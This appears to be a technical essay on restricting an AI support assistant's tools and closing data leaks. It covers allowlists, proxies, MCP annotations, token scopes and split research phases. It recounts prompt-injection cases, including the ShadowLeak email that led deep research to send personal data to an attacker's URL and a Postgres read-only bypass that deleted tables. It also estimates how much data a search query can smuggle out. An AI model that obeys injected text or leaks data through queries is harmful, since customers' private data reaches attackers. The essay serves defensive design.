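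The current version for company knowledge lets a server add more read tools, which answers the part of the complaint about harmless reads. But ChatGPT now has to rely more on the server's own labels. It can check two fixed schemas against a specification by itself, but readOnlyHint is a claim by the tool's developer, and OpenAI warns that a tool labeled read-only may still write. The support company can check the code behind the label on its own ticket server, but usually not on a server that another company runs.

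## Choosing an allowlist and enforcing it outside the model

An assistant that has to answer tickets and correct addresses needs more than search and fetch, so the company using it has to choose the tools itself and make sure the assistant can't call any others.

### Ways to choose the tools

The simplest choice is a fixed allowlist, such as the one a developer passes to OpenAI in the allowed_tools parameter. OpenAI's guide first presents the parameter as a way to reduce cost and delay, because some servers offer dozens of tools and the model has to process every definition. The guide later recommends it for security, together with approvals for sensitive actions. These two purposes can produce different lists, since a developer who wants to save money might drop ten harmless lookup tools and keep a useful one that deletes records because its definition is short.

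Unlike a list of forbidden tools, an allowlist excludes any tool the server's operator adds later until somebody has reviewed it. OpenAI's defer_loading setting saves tokens by holding back a server's tool definitions until the model looks for them, but it doesn't offer this protection because the model can still load and call every tool.

Some servers have a read-only mode that switches off all write tools at once. GitHub's MCP server has one, and the Model Context Protocol project reports that about 17% of users enable it. That figure doesn't distinguish between other users who need write tools and those who never looked at the settings. The mode is easy to use because the company makes one decision instead of judging each tool. But it keeps every read tool, including those that return private data, and removes any write tool a task may need. The project also reports that no MCP client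 let users filter tools by their annotations, so a user whose server has no read-only mode may have to pick tools by name.

A company can also set limits by role. One worker's assistant might only read tickets, while the assistant of a colleague who maintains the customer database can also call update_customer. Roles change rarely, so somebody can review them properly. But a role covers a whole job, so the assistant can call tools that the worker's current task doesn't need.

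The narrowest option is a new allowlist for each task. In OpenAI's example, a developer wants to compare a company's public announcement with private customer records. The developer first makes a request that lets the model search only the web, then passes the relevant facts to a second request that lets it search only the internal database. Customer data never gets into a web query because the web search is finished before the model can read the database. Meta gives a similar example of an agent that browses first and opens internal systems afterwards.

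### Three tasks for the support assistant

Suppose the company's workers use the assistant to summarise open tickets, answer one ticket and correct one customer's address. The table gives the shortest workable allowlist for each task.

| Task | Tools | What an injected ticket could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise open tickets | search_tickets, read_ticket | distort the summary |
| Answer ticket 4127 | read_ticket, reply_to_ticket | put text from other tickets into the reply |
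| Correct one address, typed in by the worker | search_customers, read_customer, update_customer | nothing, because the assistant reads no tickets |

The summary task is easy to secure because, although tickets may contain private details, the assistant has no tool for sending them anywhere. A read-only mode would still have given it web_search and access to the whole customer database, neither of which it needs.

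Answering a ticket is harder to secure because the person who wrote the ticket also receives the reply. An attacker can therefore inject instructions through the tool that reads the ticket and receive private data through the tool that sends the reply. The remaining defense is to limit the private data the assistant can reach. The read_ticket tool accepts any ticket number, so an injection could lead the assistant to fetch someone else's ticket and quote it. The allowlist can't prevent this, but the server could by accepting only ticket number 4127 during this session.

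Some answers also depend on the customer's record. If the company adds read_customer, the assistant has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. If an extra half minute per ticket is acceptable, the worker could instead look up the record and type in the one fact the reply needs. The close_ticket tool can stay off the list either way, because the worker can close the ticket by hand.

The tools needed for the address correction depend on where the new address comes from. If the worker types it, the assistant needs no ticket tools, and the only text from strangers it might read is what customers have entered in their own records. If the assistant has to find the address in a ticket, it also needs read_ticket, and a ticket containing injected instructions could then get it to change a different customer's record. Restricting the choice of tools can't prevent this attack, because it requires the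 same tools as the task.

A single fixed allowlist for all three tasks would have to include every tool except close_ticket and web_search, six of the eight, so the assistant would have update_customer available while summarising strangers' tickets. A read-only mode would be too restrictive, since the assistant could write the summary but couldn't send the reply or correct the address. The company does best with three separate lists. It knows the tasks in advance, so the host could show the worker a button for each task and apply the matching list when the worker presses one.

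### Telling the model or removing the tools

The company could write any of these lists into the assistant's standing instructions and leave all eight tools in place. Rohith Uppala, an independent researcher, measured how well that works in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026). Uppala assembled 507 tool definitions for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each with a domain such as payments or analytics. Uppala also wrote 200 tasks in which an agent from one domain received a request that required a tool from another.

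The tasks came in four groups of 50. The requester named the forbidden operation outright in one group, only implied it in another, claimed the authority to override the rules in a third, and began with a harmless step that led to a forbidden one in the fourth.

Three models each attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received the tools of both domains (between 71 and 182) without any guidance. The second added an instruction that named every permitted tool and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and the servers) removed the other domain's tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

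| Model | No guidance | Instruction | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The instruction made a large difference for Llama and Haiku and a small one for Qwen. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals are 1.8% to 7.7% for Llama and 30.5% to 43.9% for Qwen. Claims of authority were especially effective against Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without the instruction and 22% with it. When a request only implied the forbidden operation, the instruction had no visible benefit for Qwen, whose rate was 52% without it and 58% with it, a difference of three tasks.

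These rates probably overstate the problem, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task. A model that would otherwise have declined could obey the instruction only by calling a permitted tool that didn't fit the task. In a second experiment, Uppala let the models decline to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With only the instruction in place, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Haiku may have been reluctant to call tools in general, since it also completed fewer than 20% of 140 harmless requests.

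There are other reasons not to apply the 4–37% range to a current assistant. Uppala tried only one wording of the instruction, and none of the three models is among the strongest of 2026. The manipulation was also in the user's request, whereas the support company worries more about manipulation in tickets. The experiment does show that an operator can't tell in advance how well a model will obey, because two models of similar size received the same instruction and one broke it nine times as often as the other.

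### Why removing the tools gives zero

In Uppala's design, each agent presents a signed token that contains its role, and a policy file lists the domains that each role may use. When the host requests the tool list, the proxy returns only tools from those domains. The model can choose only from that list, so no request can make it choose a forbidden tool. The 0% therefore follows from the design, and testing more than 200 tasks wouldn't change it.

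An injection could still get the model to write a call to a tool that isn't on its allowlist, so the proxy checks each call against the policy again before forwarding it.

The proxy adds little delay. On a single test machine, its median processing time for a tool list was about 1.5 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond. The proxy would take longer over a network or with many simultaneous users.

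Unlike a host's allowlist, a proxy applies the same policy to every application that connects through it, and server operators don't have to cooperate. This works only if applications can't bypass the proxy, which the company could ensure by giving the services' credentials only to the proxy.

Those credentials need their own limits. OpenAI's built-in Gmail connector has six read-only tools, but five of them require the gmail.modify permission, which also allows changes to the mailbox. The tool list keeps the model from changing mail, but someone who stole the access token could still do so. OpenAI's Google Drive connector avoids this by using a read-only permission.

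The 0% rate of unauthorised calls also leaves out misuse of permitted tools, because it counts only calls to forbidden ones. Uppala's tags separate tools by domain, not by whether they read or write data, so an agent with the payments role is allowed to call every payment tool. If it refunded the wrong customer, the rate would still be 0%.

Uppala's second experiment suggests that this matters. With the forbidden tools removed, Llama still made a tool call on 71% of the requests it couldn't satisfy, and Qwen did on 14%. Unless the models invented tool names, those calls went to permitted tools that didn't fit the request. Similarly, an assistant that can't correct an address but has reply_to_ticket on its allowlist might tell the customer that it has corrected the address.

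Removing the tools had no consistent effect on the models' success with harmless requests. Compared with the instruction, it raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1%, lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, and barely changed Haiku's. The proxy never blocked a permitted call, so Uppala attributes the differences to the change in which tools each model was shown.

The guarantee depends on a correct policy, correct tags and a safe signing key. Uppala also excludes from its scope attacks that insert a malicious description into the tool registry and attacks in which the agent hands its task to a second agent with broader permissions.

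### Letting the model pick before it reads

If workers can ask for anything, the company can't write every allowlist in advance, and the model may have to pick its own tools. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4o in *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in a simulated office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases.

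In a defence called a tool filter, the model receives the user's request and lists the tools it will need. The software withdraws all the others before the agent starts to read outside data. An attacker who controls an email or a web page therefore cannot influence the list, though one who controls a tool's description might.

The filter reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o to 7.5%, from an undefended rate given as 47.7% in one of the paper's tables and 57.7% in another. Under attack, the agent also completed the user's task without harmful side effects more often, in 56.3% of cases instead of 50.0%.

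The filter also reduces the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking. Two later papers report retests on the same benchmark with GPT-4o. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the share fell from 83.8% to 71.2%, averaged over the four environments. In *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), it fell from 71.1% to 62.8%. Both papers promote a rival defence, so the researchers had no incentive to favour the filter, but their results agree that it loses roughly one task in ten. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the filter removing whole tools where blocking a single harmful call would be enough.

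Debenedetti and colleagues also report that in 17% of their test cases, or about 107 of 629, the tools the task needs are enough to carry out the attack. Even with a perfect choice of tools, the attack would still be possible in those cases. The measured success rate is lower because the model doesn't follow every injection it reads.

The 17% is specific to this benchmark. The filter did well mainly because many of the user tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goal requires a write. In the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, attacks succeeded with the filter on in 2.9% of the office cases but 15.3% of the banking cases, perhaps because more of the banking tasks involve payments. In the support company, summarising tickets resembles the tasks that only require reading, while answering a ticket requires tools that can also serve the attacker.

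Debenedetti and colleagues describe other situations in which the filter fails. The agent may not be able to plan its tools in advance. If a worker asks the assistant to "deal with" ticket 4127, only the ticket shows whether it needs a reply or a change of address, and by then the assistant has read the attacker's text. An injection could also remain in a long conversation until a later task gives the agent the tools the attack needs. This could happen if a worker asks for a summary and then for an address correction in the same session. Starting each task with an empty context keeps the injection from carrying over.

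### Redrawing the list at every step

Later systems try to handle tasks that nobody can plan in advance. AgenTRIM, from Fujitsu's research laboratories, first builds an inventory of an agent's tools from its code and test runs. By default, it labels tools that only read as low risk and tools that also change something as high risk.

AgenTRIM adjusts the allowlist at each step of the agent's work. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps access to all the low-risk tools. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it named. If it proposes both, the high-risk calls wait for a later step. A second model then reads a short summary of the task's progress and approves or rejects each high-risk call.

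Betser and colleagues compared their system with the tool filter, again using GPT-4o.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success, all cases | Attack success, Slack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 24.3% | 56.4% |
| Tool filter | 62.8% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 2.3% | 12.7% |

AgenTRIM did better overall on both counts, at about twice the running cost and 1.85 times the delay. In the Slack cases, though, the much simpler tool filter stopped more attacks. Most of AgenTRIM's failures came from one injection that gets the agent to open a web page. Opening a page requires only a read tool, and AgenTRIM leaves all read tools available by default. The support assistant would have the same weakness, because web_search would stay on its list while it read tickets. The company could fix that by labelling web_search as high risk, which AgenTRIM allows.

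AgenTRIM also returns part of the decision to a model. The second model reads a summary that draws on tool results, so the summary might contain an attacker's text. All these tests used fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

Another approach is to write rules for individual calls. Zhang and colleagues describe Progent, a 2025 system, as a language for writing these privilege policies. Betser and colleagues report that Progent loses more useful work than AgenTRIM, but they took Progent's results from another paper with a different baseline, so the ranking is only approximate. *Indirect Prompt Injections* proposes two filters between the agent and its tools, one for the input to each call and one for the output. It reports an attack success rate of 0%, or the lowest of any defence compared, on four benchmarks that include AgentDojo. Scores that low are a reason to think the field needs stronger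 benchmarks, which is the question in the paper's subtitle.

*StepGuard* (2026) uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, to test a model that screens tool calls. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to plan as it goes, and some of the outside text contains instructions that the agent ought to follow. A tool list chosen at the start works poorly for such tasks.

The support company can avoid most of this difficulty. When the work depends on what a ticket says, the assistant could start with only read_ticket and suggest one of the known tasks. The worker would then start that task in a new session with the allowlist already written for it. A ticket containing injected instructions could still produce a bad suggestion, but the worker would choose the tools.

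## Checking that a read-only tool only reads

The support company's shortest allowlist contains search_tickets and read_ticket, and it protects the data from changes only if both tools do nothing but read. The company needs better evidence of this than the tools' names or any read-only label from the server's developer, because OpenAI warns that a tool with that label may still write. ChatGPT's deep research excludes write tools, but it would probably call a mislabelled one as readily as any read tool.

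### The four hints

These labels are MCP's tool annotations, introduced in the protocol's March 2025 revision. Four of them are yes-or-no claims about a tool's behaviour, each with a default value if the developer omits it.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool doesn't modify its environment | false | skip the confirmation |
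| destructiveHint | the tool may destroy data, not just add to it | true | show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | repeating the same call is safe | false | retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | the tool deals with outside parties | true | check the output for untrusted content |

If the ticket server's developer labels nothing, a host that follows the defaults will treat read_ticket as a tool that may destroy data. This is safe but annoying. Salesforce's *General Best Practices*, a guide for companies that connect agents to its business software, warns that an unlabelled query tool will trigger needless "are you sure?" prompts and that some hosts ignore annotations altogether.

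Even an honest developer can find the hints hard to fill in. The reply_to_ticket tool adds a message and overwrites nothing, so destructiveHint could be false, although nobody can take back a message sent to the wrong customer. For read_ticket, openWorldHint is the difficult hint. The Model Context Protocol project tells developers to set it to false on tools with a closed domain, which could describe the company's own ticket database. But strangers write the tickets, so a host that relaxed its checks because of that setting would relax them for the assistant's main source of injections.

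### What an untrusted hint is worth

Because a server can mislabel its tools, the protocol requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Reviewers of the original proposal disagreed about whether hints were any use under that rule. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but asked what a host could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint, make distrust the default and let each host decide how much weight to give it based on what the host knows about the server.

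Hosmer's position is the safest, but it discards some useful warnings. If an untrusted server labels a tool destructive, acting on that label only adds checks. The danger comes from labels that remove checks, mainly readOnlyHint, which hosts use to skip a confirmation. A host could let any server's hints add checks, but let only a trusted server's hints remove them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the protocol's own documentation for C# developers, is stricter and tells hosts never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

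Deciding which servers to trust is harder. According to the Model Context Protocol project, most hosts trust any installed server. Under that practice the rule protects almost nobody, because a server must be installed before it can label a tool for the host.

Developers have since proposed more annotations. In March 2026 five proposals were open:

- two drafts, one on trust and sensitivity, written by GitHub and OpenAI staff, and one on governance and user experience
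- three earlier-stage proposals for single hints, named unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic was forming to work through them. According to a Model Context Protocol page, the group can only make recommendations, so any change still has to go through the normal process for amending the specification.

None of these proposals would correct a false readOnlyHint. The project suggests asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. It argues that an annotation that is useful only when true belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. By that test, the company shouldn't rely on readOnlyHint to prevent changes to its customer records.

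### How many tools have labels

Many tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, requested the tool list of every remote server in MCP's official registry in July 2026. They received 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers, and 26.0% of the tools had none of the four hints. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47.2%.

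Servers that run on the user's own machine are no better labelled. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of them at random and got 195 to start. Of the 2,766 tools on those 195 servers, 58.8% had no hints. On each server, either all of the tools had hints or none did, which suggests that developers add hints out of habit and don't judge each tool separately.

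If the support company's host admitted only tools labelled read-only, it would therefore exclude many harmless ones. Both counts also cover only what developers declare, so they don't show how many of the labels are true.

### The token behind the tool

A tool labeled read-only should only read, but its access token determines what it can do. The Gmail connector's token, for example, allows more than its tools need. The table compares this connector with four others from OpenAI's guide to remote servers. All five have tools that only search, list or read.

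| Service | Scope for reading content | Could the token also change data? |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | gmail.modify | yes |
| Outlook mail | Mail.Read | no |
| Google Calendar | calendar.events | yes |
| Outlook Calendar | Calendars.Read | no |
| Google Drive | drive.readonly | no |

The Gmail tool's permission, gmail.modify, allows sending mail and moving it to the bin as well as reading it, while the Outlook tool's permission, Mail.Read, allows only reading. Both tools look equally harmless to the model despite this difference.

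The difference matters when the tool layer fails, for example because a tool has a bug or does more than its description states. Microsoft would refuse an attempt to send or delete a message with the Outlook token, but Google would accept one with the Gmail token. Because of the Gmail token's broad scope, an attacker could then email the contents of the mailbox to an outside address, which the read-only tools had seemed to prevent.

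A company can't fix this by choosing other tools from the Gmail connector, but it can look for an MCP server that works with a read-only scope. It should also consider who receives the token, because a developer who connects a remote server through OpenAI's API passes the token to that server. If the token is broad, the server's operator can change data without using the advertised tools.

In some services, what a token permits depends on who signs in. Every call through Salesforce's hosted server runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection. Salesforce presents this as an advantage because the agent follows the company's existing access rules. But if a manager who may edit every customer record connects the agent, its read tools also run with those editing rights. The company could avoid this by connecting the agent through a read-only account.

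A read-only scope may still be broad. OpenAI's SharePoint search tool needs the Sites.Read.All and Files.Read.All permissions, which don't allow changes but let the connector read far more than one task is likely to need.

### Read-only promises in code

The database equivalent of a token is a role, an account with its own set of permissions. Three flaws in two database servers show why a role is better evidence that a tool only reads than a statement that the server is read-only.

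The first was in a reference server that Anthropic published for Postgres, a widely used database. The server let an agent run its own queries. Its code switched the database into a mode that blocks all writes before each query and switched it back afterwards. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that a query could end that mode early, and the rest of the query then ran with the full rights of the server's role. In Datadog's demonstration, a chatbot user got the agent to delete every table.

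The flaw was there from the first release on 19 November 2024, and an independent researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog found it separately and sent Anthropic a report with a patch in April 2025. Anthropic fixed the code in its repository at the end of May and archived the server, but didn't release the fixed version as a package. In August people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week.

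The patch allows only one statement per call and discards the database connection afterwards. Datadog also recommends a restricted role, which would have blocked unauthorised writes even in the vulnerable version. With the role alone, an attacker could still have changed the settings of a connection shared with other users and made their slower queries fail, causing an outage without changing the data.

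Amazon's cloud division, AWS, disclosed the other two flaws in September 2026, both in its own Postgres server. The server checked queries against a list of forbidden inputs. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the list was incomplete, so crafted text in content the user submitted could change data despite the read-only limit. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that the same check could also let an attacker run commands on the machine that hosted the database, but only if a company hosted its own Postgres and had given the server's role administrator rights or the right to run programs.

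AWS fixed both flaws in version 1.1.7. AWS still calls a role with minimal privileges "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit regardless of which query reaches it. For read-only use, it recommends granting the role only the rights to connect and to read the parts of the database the agent needs.

At the support company, search_customers, read_customer and update_customer might all run on one server with one role. That role must allow writes for update_customer to work, so a flaw in read_customer could change a record. The company could instead run two copies of the server. One would offer only the two read tools and use a role that can't write. The assistant would connect to the other copy only to correct an address.

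### Checking the code against the description

A token or role can't always be made narrow enough, and it restricts only what a tool can do in the service that issued it. A ticket tool with a read-only token could still write files on the machine where it runs or send the ticket to another company. Someone has to examine the server's code or watch it run to find out whether it does either.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%) as inconsistent. In most of these, the description promised something the code didn't do, omitted a function or was too vague. Undeclared side effects accounted for 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or about 2.5% of all tools. These side effects include changes to stored data or settings, transfers of data to outsiders,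 and heavy use of computing resources.

One tool was described as a safe way to query a salaries database, but its code ran any query it received and saved the changes. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. The developers may not have meant any harm, since descriptions also go out of date when the code changes.

Shi and colleagues asked a language model about each tool twice, once whether the description and code agreed and once whether they disagreed, and used a third prompt to settle any conflict. On a test set of 400 real tools, this method found 192 of the 197 inconsistent ones and raised 8 false alarms among the other 203. If false alarms were as common in the full study, roughly 600 of the 1,907 flagged tools would be consistent, and the overall share of inconsistent tools would be nearer 7% than 10%. On the same 400 tools,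 the conventional code scanners Semgrep and Bandit found only 5 and 34 of the 197. They look for known dangerous patterns, and a write that the description doesn't mention may be ordinary code.

A different approach is to ignore the description's promises and list what the server is able to do. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a program called mcp-sec-audit for this. It has two parts:

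- The static part searches Python code and tool descriptions for keywords and patterns associated with abilities such as writing files, running commands or opening network connections.
- The dynamic part runs the server in an isolated container and sends hostile inputs to its tools. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records the files, commands and network connections the server uses.

The program then combines its findings into a risk score and suggests restrictions, such as giving the server read-only access to the folders it needs.

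Huang and colleagues tested both parts on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The dynamic part flagged all nine. The static part flagged only the two written in Python, because it couldn't analyse JavaScript, the language of the other seven. It gave those seven a risk score of zero, which a hurried reviewer could mistake for a clean result.

The 9 out of 9 result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The test included no safe servers, so it doesn't show how often the program would flag a harmless one. Five of the JavaScript servers also received the same score, 60.7, although their faults ranged from outdated packages to misleading names. The monitor may have detected something these servers had in common rather than their individual faults.

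The static part also ran on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks through tool descriptions. Huang and colleagues report two detection rates for these samples, 100% and 74.7%. The 100% rate counts only samples with explicit signs of a risky ability, the signs the program searches for. The program rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk, even though they come from a collection of attacks. These tests don't measure how many servers in ordinary use have excessive abilities.

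Other evidence also suggests treating a scanner's output as a list of things to check by hand. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness and then manually checked a sample of the alerts. Only 24% of the sampled alerts for over-broad permissions were correct. Scanners could still save the support company time, because reading a few flagged lines is quicker than reading a whole server's code.

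Watching the server run may not show whether a database tool only reads, either. The kernel monitor would record a connection to the database whether read_customer read a record or secretly changed it. The database's own log could show which happened, and giving the tool a database role without write permission would make the change fail.

### Tools that change after approval

A review doesn't cover later changes to the server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that almost all hosts make new tools available as soon as a server adds them, without asking the user. The company's allowlists would block a new tool, but not a changed version of read_ticket. *ETDI* (2025) explains that hosts may not ask for approval again if the tool's name and version number stay the same. It proposes tying tool definitions to OAuth and checking them against access policies.

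Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the official registry had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, for example by rewriting a description. Most such edits are presumably harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name, and MCP doesn't notify anyone who has already installed the server.

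The servers that changed silently had about three times the odds of a serious scanner finding. This is a correlation, and many of the scanner's alerts are wrong, but the company still has reason to recheck a server that changes without notice.

The registry can't show whether a tool has changed, because none of its 72,606 version records contain tool definitions. The company therefore has to compare each definition with its own reviewed copy, which reveals some kinds of change more clearly than others. The table covers the main kinds listed in *MCP-38*, plus the addition of new tools.

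| Change | Does comparing definitions reveal it? |
|---|---|
| New description, parameters or annotations | yes |
| New tool | yes |
| Server moved to another address | only if the company also recorded the address |
| New code behind the same definition | no |
| Compromised software that the server depends on | no |

For a server on its own machines, the company can cover the last two rows by pinning the versions of the server and its dependencies and reviewing each update. It can't do that for a server somebody else runs, where the operator can replace the code at any time without the host detecting it. The token is the only one of these checks that still limits what the replaced code can change.

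*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tested a policy of rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past, using 89 days of registry data. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most earlier changes caught only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed later. About half of the later changes were in servers too new to have a history. An automatic comparison takes little enough compute to run on every server, so a company with three servers has no reason to check only some of them.

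### The order of checks

The company should start with the check that still holds if the others turn out to be wrong. For the customer database, the order would be:

1. Token. Give the read tools a role that can read the necessary tables and nothing else, then try to change a test record with it. If the database refuses, a false label or a flaw in the server's query code can't change customer records through that role.
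2. Server code. Look for effects outside the database, such as files written or data sent to other companies. If another company hosts the server and won't show its code, leave this check marked as not done and give the server access only to data the company would trust its operator with.
3. Annotation. Compare each hint with what the first two checks found. If a tool labelled read-only turns out to write, distrust the server's other labels too. If the label is merely missing, record the tool as read-only in the host's own settings.
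4. Change detection. Save the approved definitions, the server's address and, where possible, its exact version. Compare them before each session, and if anything differs, have the host withdraw the tool until somebody has repeated the first three checks.

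## Closing the ways data leaves through reading

Even a tool that passes all these checks and changes no data sends something out when the agent calls it. To ask a search provider about deliveries to 14 Mill Lane, the support assistant has to give the provider that address. Opening a web page also sends data out, because the site receives the full URL, including anything the model has added to it.

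A request can even reveal something that isn't in its text. For example, instructions injected into a ticket could get the assistant to open one public page if a customer owes money and another if not. Neither URL contains private data, but anyone who can see which page the assistant opened learns whether the customer owes money.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can leak data through its queries without any planted instructions. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to go back and forth between a company's documents and the web. A second model, shown only the agent's web queries, tried to work out private facts in the documents. A run counted as a leak if the second model got at least part of one private fact right.

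In one example, an agent searches twice for a supermarket's growth in online traffic in 2020, finds the 15% figure in an internal document, and uses it in a third query on another subject. Each query reveals little alone, but together they let an observer infer the supermarket's growth, which is known as the mosaic effect.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, leaked data in 34.0% of runs. An instruction that described the risk lowered this rate to 25.5%, and its effect on five other models ranged from large to almost none. Training the model only to solve more tasks raised the rate to 51.8%, partly because the model searched more. Training that also penalised leaks lowered the rate to 6.5%, and the model solved 58.1% of tasks, up from 48.7% before training.

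These rates come from a deliberately hard test. The observer saw every query in order, as a search provider might, while the owner of a single website would see much less. For some of the scoring, the observer also received the private questions and only had to guess the answers. But the result for task training should still concern a company that judges its assistant only by how many questions it answers.

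### Two tests on ChatGPT's deep research

Attackers can make such leaks more likely. In the 2025 test by Embrace The Red, the author connected deep research to Linear, a service for tracking tasks and bugs, and to their own server, which had only search and fetch. A Linear ticket and the server's tool description contained planted instructions. The author then asked for a table of open issues.

ChatGPT put text from the Linear tickets, including the credentials mentioned earlier, into its queries to the author's server. Some queries also imitated a caveman's speech, as the tool description had instructed, so the description influenced what the model wrote. The post gives no success rate. It concludes that all tools connected to a research run share one trust boundary, because the agent can use data from any of them to query any other.

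Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a leak through the browser built into ChatGPT's deep research. The researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent took a name and address from another message and opened a URL containing them on a server the researchers controlled. The user didn't have to click anything and saw no sign of the leak. The request to the server came from OpenAI's computers, so a company's own network defences couldn't have detected it.

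Radware reports a 100% success rate "in repeated tests", but doesn't give the number of tests. Several earlier versions of the attack failed, so the rate applies to the final version and not to a typical attacker's first attempt. Radware also sells security products, and the same page advertises one for protecting agents. OpenAI's acknowledgement of the flaw is better evidence that it was real. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

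OpenAI had anticipated this kind of theft. Its *Deep Research System Card*, published in February 2025, lists safeguards that should have made both leaks harder.

| Safeguard | Embrace The Red's test | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist injections | did not prevent the leak | did not prevent the leak |
| No building or opening of arbitrary URLs | irrelevant, because the data left in a search query | should have applied, but the agent opened the researchers' URL |
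| No internet access for the Python tool | irrelevant, because the agent did not need Python | irrelevant, because the agent used the browser |

Neither company explains why the URL rule failed to stop ShadowLeak. The card describes an agent that reads websites and files supplied by the user, so OpenAI may have loosened the rule when it added connectors, or the rule may have had a gap from the start.

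The card's test results are also weak evidence about leaks, because all five attack goals were to change the final answer, for example by making it recommend a website, rather than to send data out. Text attacks succeeded 1.5% to 4.0% of the time before the safety training, depending on the attacker's goal, and at most 0.5% afterwards. OpenAI warned that real attacks would probably be more advanced than its tests.

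### Separating public and private research

OpenAI advises searching the web first and opening private data in a second request. In the reverse order, notes from the private request could carry customer data into a web search.

Suppose a support worker wants to know whether a courier strike will delay the parcel in ticket 4127. The company could split the work as follows.

| | Public phase | Private phase |
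|---|---|---|
| Tools | web_search | read_ticket, search_customers, read_customer |
| Text the assistant starts with | a question about courier strikes, without customer details | the ticket number, the worker's question and the notes from the public phase |
| What an injection could still do | put false claims into the notes | distort the answer |

Neither phase has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, because the public phase has no private data and the private phase has no outward channel. For this to work, the host must start the private phase with only the listed text in its context, never pass anything back to the public phase, and not load images in the answer. Someone should also check any links before opening them, as OpenAI advises.

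The split prevents the assistant from using a customer record to decide what to search for. If the strike affects only some regions, the assistant has to collect notes on all of them during the public phase, or the worker has to type in the customer's region. Typing the region discloses something about the customer, but much less than typing the address would. Workers can still type the whole address, so the company has to explain why the phases are separate.

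How often this drawback matters depends on the work. Gurung and colleagues found that tasks in DRBench, an existing benchmark for company research, needed little exchange between internal documents and the web, so an agent could research both in parallel. Phasing would suit those tasks, but it would rule out many in *MosaicLeaks*, where the answer from an internal document often supplies the subject of the next web search. Gurung and colleagues deliberately designed the *MosaicLeaks* tasks this way, so the tasks don't show how common such work is.

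Phasing also doesn't protect data from the servers in the private phase. If an outside company hosts the ticket server, the assistant could still put text from the customer database into a ticket search. The company using the assistant would need to run the ticket server itself, trust its operator, or separate the ticket server from the customer database as well.

### Checking what a call contains

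OpenAI also advises developers to check tool arguments against a fixed format. The host or a proxy runs this check before forwarding a call, so it doesn't depend on the model. It works well for arguments that don't need free text, such as the ticket number in read_ticket or the id in fetch.

Search queries need much more freedom. Suppose the host limits a query to 60 characters and allows only the 26 letters and the space, which makes 27 symbols. Each character then carries at most log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and the whole query at most about 285 bits. A 16-digit number, such as a payment card number, has 10¹⁶ possible values and needs log₂ 10¹⁶, or about 53 bits, so one query can carry five card numbers.

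Banning digits doesn't prevent this, because letters can stand for them. A 16-digit number can be encoded in 12 characters drawn from the 27 symbols, so a 60-character query can hold five such numbers. A check for ordinary words might catch the resulting gibberish, but a home address is already mostly ordinary words, and a short one fits in the query without encoding.

A tighter format leaves less room.

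| What the host accepts | Most bits per call | Calls needed for one 16-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 60 characters from 27 symbols | 285 | 1 |
| 10 characters from 27 symbols | 48 | 2 |
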